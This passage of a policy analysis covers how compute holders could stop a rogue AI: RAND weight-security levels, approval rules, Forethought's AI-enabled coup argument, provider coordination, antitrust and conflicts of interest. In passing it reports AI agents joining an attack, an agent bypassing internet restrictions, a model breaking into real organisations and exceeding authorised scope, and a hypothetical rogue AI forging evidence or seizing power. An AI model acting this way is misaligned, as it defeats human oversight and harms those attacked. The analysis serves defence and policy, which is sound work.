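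RAND's security levels cover insider threats only from SL3 up, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, five of which work mainly through people. An adversary could bribe or persuade an employee, extort one, train a candidate and get that person hired, gain leverage over the company through an investment, or get its leaders to agree to give access. An employee who thinks AI is moving too fast might help an adversary posing as a campaigner. A rogue AI could try the same deception by message.

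For SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, at most 50 have direct access on an isolated network, and at most 20 copy the weights. The experts disagreed strongly about such caps. Some wanted to cut access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

Limits on output can make theft slow even for someone with access. In one of RAND's examples, each researcher may take 1 GB a month out of the secure system. One researcher would need 83 years to steal a 1,000 GB model. RAND advises assuming that a useful copy could be a tenth of that size, which cuts the time to about eight years. If all 50 people with a quota worked together, they could take the smaller copy in two months.

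But these limits do nothing about misuse inside the data centre. Somebody who runs the company's model on its chips doesn't have to take the weights anywhere. RAND's levels explicitly cover only theft and copying, so a company could reach SL3 for its weights and still let one administrator redirect thousands of chips.

Developers have said little about which level they meet. Anthropic said the stronger protections it introduced in May 2025 included two-person authorisation for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. But its policy at the time did not require those protections to stop sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic was not claiming full SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year recommended security at roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on the dangerous capability, but these levels were only targets. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation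 FAR.AI, said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A company that did so would fall short of SL2.

Designs like those Ding took are harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scheme to technical know-how, some of which an employee can pass on in a brief conversation. RAND thinks most frontier developers might already protect such knowledge at close to the scheme's lower levels.

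### Two-person approval, separated duties and logs

Two-person approval means that a sensitive action, such as copying weights or changing the code that controls access to them, goes ahead only if a second authorised person agrees. Suppose 1% of the staff who can approve a change are corrupt. If the system picks the approver at random, a corrupt employee has a 1% chance of getting a corrupt one. If the employee can choose among 49 colleagues and knows whom to ask, the chance that at least one is corrupt is:

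1 − 0.99^49 = 39%

Choosing the approver at random makes the approval rule far stronger with almost no extra effort. It helps less if busy approvers agree to every request.

Each approval takes as long as finding and briefing a second person, perhaps minutes for a simple change and days for a complicated one. RAND's 24-hour wait at SL4 is much slower for simple changes, but it prevents an attacker who has got into several employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight. Applying that wait to a whole cloud would have been disastrous in an emergency such as Google's June 2025 outage.

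Companies keep an emergency route that skips some of the checks, and a malicious insider would naturally target it. Honest staff can also do damage that way, as in the smaller Azure Front Door outage of October 2025. One compromise is to let a single engineer stop something immediately but require a second person to start anything new. Stopping jobs can also do damage, but it doesn't let anyone use the chips.

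Separated duties split a task so that no single role includes every step. The engineer who writes a change can't release it, the people who start jobs can't raise their own quotas, and the administrators who run the fleet can't edit the logs. Each split adds a handover and usually requires more staff. For SL3, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger. Two dozen people would be 12% of a neocloud with 200 employees. A company with 10,000 employees would need 500 people but could more easily pay them. This is some of the better evidence that large holders of compute can be easier to secure.

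Access logs record who did what and when. They hardly delay work, but they don't prevent misuse, and their value depends on how soon somebody reads them. Google had the records of Ding's uploads but searched them too late. Automatic alerts would be quicker, but false alarms would interrupt honest work and take analysts' time.

### When the insiders are the leaders

These safeguards work against employees because someone above them enforces the rules. A chief executive may be able to change the rules, replace the security chief or order both approvers to agree. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that advanced AI would make this much more dangerous.

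Even dictators now depend on soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their decisions, and many of those people can refuse. If AI systems did the same work, a few leaders could seize power without winning over many supporters. Forethought describes three ways AI could help them: they could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, build in secret loyalties that other people's tests don't detect, or keep the most powerful systems for their own use. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects the most likely to try.

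Such a takeover would be the most complete kind of capture for a compute holder. An outside intruder in Google's control plane would risk engineers cutting the power, whereas Google's leaders could tell the engineers to leave it on. Those leaders would control about a quarter of the world's AI compute, based on the total at the end of 2025.

The argument assumes that AI can replace the people whose cooperation matters. Forethought describes systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as hacking, weapons development and strategy. The internal agents that METR reviewed in early 2026 were far less capable. Data centres also need technicians, guards and electricity from companies with their own staff. Leaders who could automate programming but not repairs would still depend on people who could refuse, though fewer of them.

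Another assumption is that the AI would obey. In the Hugging Face attack, some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part, but most of those on the message board joined in. A leader could also have the model retrained to refuse less often. But an AI able to run a coup might not hand over power afterwards. One commenter on the Forethought report argued that a human coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it. If so, a takeover by leaders could become a takeover by a rogue AI that already had a whole fleet.

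Exclusive access is the most realistic of the assumptions today, since developers already use some models they haven't released. Control over the chips varies more. OpenAI's leaders would need Microsoft, Oracle and other suppliers to keep the machines on, whereas Google owns its chips and has its own frontier lab. The argument is therefore more worrying when a company owns both the chips and the models, and it would get stronger if more developers bought their own chips.

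Forethought recommends that developers audit their models for secret loyalties and give several outside parties access to their best systems. It also wants governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent providers. These measures put some checks outside the company, where its leaders can't remove them. RAND similarly suggests that, at SL4, staff should know how to report to the FBI if a senior company official is involved.

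### Do more employees make a company safer?

A big company has thousands of employees who could refuse an order to misuse its fleet or warn the public. Staff have sometimes changed their leaders' plans. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days.

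In the OpenAI case, the staff had power because the company couldn't work without them, but they used it to support the leader against the board that was supposed to oversee him. Employees whose work AI could do would have much less of this power.

Total headcount also matters less than the number of people who know about a plan. If each of them would report it with a 10% chance, independently of the others, the chance that somebody does is:

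P(report) = 1 − 0.9^*n*

The chance that at least one person reports the plot is 88% if 20 people know about it, but only 27% if three do. A coup that needs three people is therefore much safer for the plotters than one that needs 20, regardless of how many people the company employs. The real chance of a report is probably lower, because people often stay silent when their colleagues do. In almost 40% of cases where courts convicted employees of taking data, somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, according to a US Defense Department finding that RAND cites. But people who notice such behaviour may not report it, and in Ding's case an intern helped to hide his absence.

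The risk of theft also grows with the number of people who have access. If each person has a 0.1% chance a year of stealing the weights, the yearly risk is 2% with the 20 people RAND would allow to copy them, 9.5% with 100, and 63% with 1,000.

Reducing one of the two risks increases the other only if the same people both control the fleet and monitor it. A company could let 20 people copy weights or redirect large blocks of chips, and automatically notify several hundred others, including some at its cloud supplier, whenever one of the 20 did so. RAND's 24-hour wait similarly gives several people time to see a change and block it. Leaders could still switch off the notices, so recipients outside the company would have to treat a sudden stop as a warning.

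## Can a few providers act together against a threat?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often provide shared goods that large groups fail to provide. A collective good, in his sense, is one that a group can't practically withhold from members who didn't pay for it. Stopping a rogue AI is such a good, because a cloud company that did nothing would benefit as much as one that shut down its own machines to help. A member who considers only its own interest will provide the good alone if:

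*F* × *V* > *C*

A member of a group would provide a shared good alone if *F* × *V* > *C*, where *V* is what the good is worth to the whole group, *F* is the member's share of that gain and *C* is the cost. Suppose stopping an intrusion costs $1 billion, is worth $5 billion to the owners of AI compute, and benefits them in proportion to their chips. Google, with 25% of the chips, gains $1.25 billion and would act alone. Oracle, with 5%, gains $250 million and would wait for someone else. If a thousand companies had 0.1% each, none of them would act alone unless the total gain exceeded $1 trillion.

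Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would provide the shared benefit alone. In a somewhat larger group nobody would, but the members can see who isn't contributing and can bargain. In a very large group nobody notices who isn't contributing, and people contribute only if they are forced to or if they get a "selective incentive", a benefit that goes only to contributors.

The argument holds only if the members want the same good and know roughly what it costs. Even then, a small group tends to provide too little, because each member stops contributing when its own share of the extra benefit no longer covers the extra cost. The hyperscalers meet the condition on size better than the other conditions. Most of the benefit from stopping a rogue AI would go to people outside the industry, so a company's share of the gain is smaller than its share of the chips. The companies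 also don't all want the same thing if the AI belongs to one of them.

### How many holders would have to join?

The five hyperscalers hold 71% of the world's compute, which would be enough if a rogue AI needed most of it. Reaching 90% would take between eight and about 25 more companies. CoreWeave and xAI would bring the total to about 78.5%, and the other 11.5 points would have to come from small owners. That would take six owners with 2% each, or 23 if they averaged 0.5% (100,000 H100e). Every company must be able to reach every other in an emergency, which means 10 connections among five companies and 435 among 30.

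Even 90% leaves about 2 million H100e outside the group, enough to run more than 60,000 copies of a large model. If the AI needs only a foothold, the last holders to join matter most. Suppose 20 small companies each have a 10% chance of letting the AI in, and joining cuts that to 1%:

| Small companies that have joined | Chance that the AI gets in somewhere |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 88% |
| 15 of 20 | 49% |
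| 20 of 20 | 18% |

Each of the first 15 providers to join lowers the risk by about 2.6 percentage points on average, and each of the last five by about 6.2. Olson noticed something similar in price-fixing, where a single company can spoil the agreement by staying out, which gives it great bargaining power. A small cloud provider might also profit by staying out, since it could take customers the others had turned away.

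### What joint action needs

A company that finds a rogue AI must first send the other providers information they can look for on their own machines. It could share the network addresses the AI used, stolen account names or payment details. It could also share a digital fingerprint of the model's weight file, but changing one number in the file changes the fingerprint, and providers normally can't inspect customers' files.

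In the July 2026 attack, OpenAI might have recognised its own machines up to six days sooner if Hugging Face had been able to send the attackers' addresses to every large AI company when it shut the attackers out.

The providers also need a threshold for acting. Suppose one warning in 1,000 is real, and five providers examine each warning independently. Each provider believes 80% of real warnings and 5% of false ones.

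| Providers that must agree | They act on a false warning | They miss a real threat | Chance that the threat is real if they act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 23% | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| Any two | 2.3% | 0.7% | 4% |
| Any three | 0.12% | 5.8% | 45% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 67% | 99.9% |

Requiring unanimity would almost never cause a mistaken shutdown, but it would miss two out of three real threats. A staged response therefore seems better. A warning from one provider could trigger minor, reversible steps, such as pausing new accounts, and agreement among three could trigger a shutdown.

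The table assumes that each provider checks warnings independently. If all five relied on one shared warning service that wrongly confirmed 5% of false warnings, the three-provider rule would also fail on 5% of them, about 40 times as often as in the table. Companies therefore have to share the evidence and let each recipient judge it.

The authority to cut off a customer is simpler to establish for one provider than for a group. Amazon's standard terms let it suspend an account that poses a security risk, but it can't suspend an account at Microsoft. A joint response would therefore require each company to have someone on duty who can cut off a very large customer without waiting for a board meeting.

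If a foothold at one provider is enough for a rogue AI, the group can respond only as fast as its slowest member. The single-provider cut-offs of 2025 took ten days and seven weeks.

### Shared repairs and a social network

The cloud companies have cooperated closely on security flaws. On 1 June 2017, Google researcher Jann Horn told Intel, AMD and Arm about the processor flaws now known as Meltdown and Spectre, which could let a program read other programs' data, including data belonging to other cloud customers. The chip makers, the largest clouds and operating-system developers prepared fixes in secret and planned to announce them on 9 January 2018. But outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux, the press reported a serious Intel flaw on 2 January, and the companies disclosed the flaws the next day.

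The Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws stayed secret for seven months, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft had protected most or much of their fleets before the flaws became public in January 2018. Smaller clouds had received no warning. Several of them, including OVH, Linode and Packet, set up a chat channel to work out what to do. Later that month, Intel told customers to stop installing some of its fixes because they made machines restart unexpectedly. The small group that knew in advance protected itself early and well, but it left out smaller providers, whose security also matters if an attacker needs only one way in.

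The response to HTTP/2 Rapid Reset in 2023 was quicker. Attackers opened requests to a website and cancelled them immediately, which kept them under the limit on simultaneous requests but still made the server do the work. Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, noticed the attacks on 25 August. Google measured a peak of 398 million requests per second. Google, AWS and Cloudflare strengthened their defences, privately warned web server software makers, and disclosed the flaw together on 10 October, 46 days after Cloudflare noticed the attacks. All three were under attack, and none had to cut off an important customer or give up revenue.

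Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is closer to Olson's privileged group. Anthropic gave about a dozen launch partners, including AWS, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and more than 40 other organisations access to a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Access was a selective incentive, since only participants could use the model. The partners agreed to look for flaws in their own systems but took on no joint duty to respond to an attack.

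The closest precedent for several companies cutting off one customer is the case of Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Google, Apple and Amazon all dropped it within about three days. They apparently decided separately, which suggests that large companies can act almost together without a formal agreement. Parler sued Amazon, alleging that it had conspired with Twitter, and a judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. But one small hosting company was willing to take Parler, and it was back online after five weeks. An AI that needed tens of thousands of chips would have fewer alternative providers.

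### What the AI companies have signed

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share signs that Chinese companies were copying their models. This information sharing is the closest thing the companies have to a shared warning system, but members don't have to act on what they receive.

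In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked for government support for a global effort to slow automated AI development. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They signed as individuals and did not commit their companies.

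In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. He also asked the US government for a narrow waiver from competition law so that rivals could talk about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all responded favourably the same day. Altman promised to bring in evaluators too, and his colleague Chris Lehane said the companies needed no waiver to discuss safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

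Three days later OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body would be modeled on FINRA, the private regulator of American brokers. FINRA's power comes from a law that requires brokers to join, and no such law exists for AI.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early 2027. A Chinese account of that report, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, describes plans to set rules for reporting incidents and to accredit auditors. The organisers had not decided whether the body would test models itself. They didn't expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round, although its standards could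 cover them later.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Each company promises to monitor its own models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. They also agree to meet regularly to develop standards. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord creates no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies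 that break their public promises.

Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The White House's summary did not mention a shared alarm or a plan for a joint shutdown.

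The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which French President Emmanuel Macron brokered on 9 November, comes closer to addressing joint action. Developers who signed it promise to build mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. They also promise to support rapid alerts, but they agree only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

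| Arrangement | Large compute owners taking part | Their share of compute, end of 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | 67% | Sharing information about threats |
| White House accord | Google, Meta, xAI | 39% | Each company's control of its own models |
| Paris declaration | Microsoft | 18% | Each developer's ability to shut down its models, and alerts |

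Oracle is in none of these agreements, and Amazon is only in the first. The 2026 agreements are mostly between developers, who know their models best, but cloud companies that didn't sign hold much of the power to switch off machines.

### Competition law

American law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when competitors agree to produce less or to boycott a customer. On 18 September four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the replies to Amodei's essay amounted to an illegal pact to slow down. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs accept slowdowns that each company chooses for itself. A good motive may not be enough to defend a joint slowdown. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

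Officials have mostly said that companies don't need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division offering a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. It also cites a 2014 policy statement that said sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. The statement doesn't clearly cover agreements on release dates or the pace of development.

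Joint action in an emergency is therefore easier to defend than an agreed slowdown. Sending rivals the addresses of attacking machines fits the 2014 statement well. Agreeing to cut off a customer is riskier, although briefly suspending one compromised account is much narrower than promising to delay new models. Mondaq advises companies to keep making their own decisions, which protects them in court but leaves no certainty that everyone will act.

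The department can also review a plan in advance and say whether it would sue, but private plaintiffs could still sue. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that the accord's line about regular meetings might work as the waiver Amodei wanted. I doubt it would protect the companies in a private lawsuit, since a voluntary document can't change the law. Only Congress could reliably protect them. Senators tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley has opposed any exemption.

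### Wrong shutdowns and rivalry

Anthropic's annualised revenue was $30 billion in spring 2026, or about $82 million a day. If all its suppliers wrongly cut it off for a day, it could lose much of that day's revenue, and its customers would lose work. Standard cloud contracts limit what a provider owes, but a customer of that size can negotiate its own terms. A provider usually risks less by waiting for better evidence, at least until the AI does serious harm.

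Liability for harm would instead push providers to act. Hawley has proposed making developers liable for what recklessly designed agents do, and users liable for deploying them recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The proposal as he described it doesn't mention the cloud providers that rent out the chips. Those providers would find it easier to act early if the law protected them when they cut off a customer in good faith, and if the customer were compensated.

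Rivalry makes warnings harder to trust. Google competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, so a warning from Google that a rival's model had gone rogue would help Google even if it was wrong. Several providers have also invested in the developers they might need to cut off. A rogue AI could exploit a joint system too, by faking evidence against the models that defenders were using to hunt for it. If the threshold for acting on a warning was low, one forged warning could shut down those models in several clouds at once.

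### A group that can act together can also collude

The features that help a small group of providers stop a rogue AI also help it run a cartel. Its members can watch one another, agree quietly and punish anyone who breaks the agreement. A group with a tested procedure for denying compute to a dangerous AI could use the same procedure against a new competitor, perhaps while believing the competitor was careless.

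Critics raised this concern soon after Amodei's essay. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under such an exemption. Cohere competes with those companies, but his objection is fair when applied to the planned standards body, whose founders would help decide which models need testing.

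The objection is much stronger against agreements on the pace of development than against an emergency procedure. A slowdown can last for years, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies are acting for safety or profit. The customer sees an emergency cut-off immediately, and the companies could agree that it would lapse after a few days unless a court or regulator extended it. They could also limit the procedure to systems that were attacking others or resisting shutdown, and publish the evidence afterwards.

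Small clouds and open-model developers would still need a say in how any joint response worked. They have the most to fear from a cartel, and the large companies will need their cooperation if a rogue AI can get by with a foothold at a single provider.

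## Can compute providers police AI companies they own, fund or depend on?

Cloud companies can switch off an AI developer's machines, but the largest have strong financial reasons not to. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, and all three sell their own AI models. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work several times, usually after something had gone wrong. Nothing public suggests that a provider or an investor forced them to.

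### Who owns, funds and supplies whom

Microsoft's filing for the quarter ending in March 2026 shows that it had paid OpenAI $11.8 billion of a promised $13 billion, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI is also one of Microsoft's largest customers. GeekWire reported that in early 2026 it accounted for about 45%, or about $280 billion, of the $625 billion that customers had contracted to pay Microsoft in future.

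Microsoft and OpenAI revised their partnership in October 2025. According to Directions on Microsoft (2025), Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032 but lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing needs. At the time, other companies' software could reach OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's cloud or OpenAI itself, but Amazon now sells the models too.

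Anthropic's ties to cloud companies are more complicated. When it published its accounts in October 2026, before listing on Nasdaq, it described these companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, and both had promised more on certain conditions. Their clouds and Microsoft's also sell Claude models, and brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

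| Provider and developer | Provider's own models | Provider's stake | What the developer has agreed to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | MAI | About 27% | About $280 billion (early 2026) |
| Google and Anthropic | Gemini | 13.7% | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Nova | 14.7% | At least $110 billion through 2036 |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | MAI | Much smaller | At least $44.9 billion |
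| SpaceX and Anthropic | Grok | None known | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 |

The figures for Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). Amazon's stake falls to about 11% and Google's to about 10% if shares that Anthropic may still have to issue are counted.

SpaceX is unusual because it rents compute to rivals of its own AI lab. Anthropic expected its rent to SpaceX to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, roughly two and a half times the rent in their first deal in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

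Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the table and invests in many of its customers. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and in February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of $30 billion from Nvidia and up to $50 billion from Amazon. Nvidia also owns part of CoreWeave and has promised, until 2032, to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others.

In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, The Next Web reported. Hugging Face had disclosed the July attack before OpenAI admitted its part. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open, but Hugging Face may find it harder to accuse OpenAI as a subsidiary of a company that has invested $30 billion in OpenAI.

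### Three conflicts of interest

A provider may have to judge its own model. Google decides whether Gemini is safe enough to run while earning money from it, and Meta and SpaceX are in the same position with their models. These companies can stop their systems without anyone else's agreement, but if they hesitate, no outside supplier can do it for them.

A provider that owns part of a developer may lose money on its shares if it acts. Suppose that cutting off the developer costs the provider *C*, whether or not the alarm is right, and that ignoring a real threat costs it *L*. If *p* is the chance that the threat is real, the provider gains by acting when:

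*p* × *L* > *C*

Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $159 billion at the price of the November share sale. If Amazon publicly cut Anthropic off and the share price fell by 10%, Amazon would lose about $16 billion. If a disaster halved the price, it would lose about $80 billion. On those numbers, Amazon would act only if it thought the threat was at least 20% likely to be real.

A larger stake doesn't change this threshold, because it raises both losses in the same proportion, but counting the harm to other people lowers it. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the sale price, so the same cut-off would cost its shareholders $150 billion in total. If the disaster cost them $750 billion and everyone else $10 trillion, the cut-off would be worthwhile even if the threat had only a 1.4% chance of being real. Acting on a warning with a 10% chance of being right would then be in the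 public's interest but not in Amazon's.

The third conflict arises when the developer is a very large customer. Anthropic's rent is $3.1 billion a month, so SpaceX would lose about $100 million for each day that it cut Anthropic off and collected no rent. It could recover some of that by renting the chips to others, as long as chips remain scarce. One cloud company in the FTC study described below similarly expected to resell its partner's capacity or use it internally if the partner defaulted.

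Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not it uses it. A supplier therefore loses little if Anthropic pauses its own work, but could lose a lot by switching off the machines, because Anthropic would be unlikely to pay for the time they were off.

SpaceX might also act against Anthropic on weak evidence, because its own lab competes with Anthropic and could gain. InterCapital, an investment firm, writes that the original deal let either side leave with 90 days' notice, though later agreements may have changed this. A 90-day wait is far too long in an emergency, but the threat of leaving would give SpaceX influence over Anthropic if Anthropic had no spare chips elsewhere.

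### What competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has published the most detailed official account of these partnerships. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about three of them, and its staff reported in FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The staff removed many details to protect business secrets, and did not say which company had agreed to what. The terms varied, but included:

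- shares in the developer and a portion of its revenue
- a right to be consulted, or to hear about important decisions in advance
- a promise by the developer to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud
- access for the provider to the developer's models, methods and financial data
- an exchange of engineers, who sometimes spent most of their time at the other company

In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.

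The staff were concerned that other developers might find it harder to get chips and skilled people, that developers might find it costly to change provider, and that providers might use what they learned to build competing products. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, dissented from part of the report.

The study was about competition, so it doesn't settle how well a provider could police its partner. A right to advance notice of a release could help a provider object on safety grounds, but the staff found that companies had used their rights to differing extents. The high cost of changing providers gives a cloud company more power over a developer, but it also gives the developer a reason to spread its work over several clouds, as Anthropic has done. Each cloud can then stop only part of that work.

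Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked the narrower question of whether the same partnerships counted as mergers that it could investigate, and decided in 2024 and 2025 that none did. It found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic's policy, and that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was too small in Britain to qualify. It also found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but did not control it, partly because OpenAI had come to rely less on Microsoft for compute.

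An investor that influences an AI company without controlling it can argue against a risky training run but can't forbid it, unless its supply contract lets it withhold the chips. Competition law may also discourage closer oversight. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership.

The FTC opened a new inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive practices and dangers to consumers, not the partnerships. According to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, the agency expects to demand documents and question executives, and plans to examine METR, the organisation that investigated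 the July attack.

The FTC inquiry could produce fines and might reveal how the companies decided what was safe enough, but it probably won't stop a model. A senior FTC official said the agency was not telling the companies to stop, according to ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*.

### Do AI companies restrain their own systems?

If developers reliably stopped dangerous work themselves, it would matter less that their providers have reasons to look away. Four decisions in 2026 give some evidence that they do:

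| When | What the company stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | The July attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its discovery that Claude had broken into real organisations |
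| September | OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training that got around internet restrictions on 20 September |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra*, a September post. Anthropic announced its own measures on 31 August. The Press Trust of India reported the trigger for OpenAI's second pause, but the Associated Press linked that pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters carried the *Wall Street Journal*'s report on GPT-6.1 Astra.

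Three of the four decisions followed an incident, and the companies resumed much of the work within weeks. Pausing was still better than carrying on, and the September pause was broad. But reacting to incidents is a poor defence against a rogue AI whose first serious act might be hard to reverse.

The shelved release is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public could use the model. Giving up a release is also expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and OpenAI's sales probably depend on new models in a similar way. But OpenAI could still sell the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny by then, and might have decided differently under less.

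The companies made all four decisions. Amazon and Google could not have outvoted Anthropic's management, because their shares carry no votes. A company that the founders control holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust can elect most of the board. OpenAI's suppliers owned nearly all the chips it used, so they had the power to intervene, but none has said that it did.

The main evidence against self-restraint is a promise that Anthropic withdrew. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. The company also began publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports.

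A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, less careful companies may end up with the most capable models. But the condition would rarely require a pause. Yeni Şafak reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead among paid models for long, and Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by only about four months.

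Anthropic did pause some work six months after withdrawing the promise, so a company can show restraint without having promised to. But in a draft of its prospectus, the company said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to compete, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the final version to mean that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

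Anthropic's computing bills add to the pressure. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fell due in the year after 30 September 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the share sale, so it could afford a long pause, though it would still be paying for idle chips.

### What owners can do that outsiders can't

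Owners have advantages as overseers. FTC staff found that engineers who worked at a partner company were, in one respondent's words, "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Those engineers would understand a developer's systems far better than an inspector who arrived after an accident. A provider that runs the machines can also respond within minutes, and Google can shut down Gemini without anyone else's permission.

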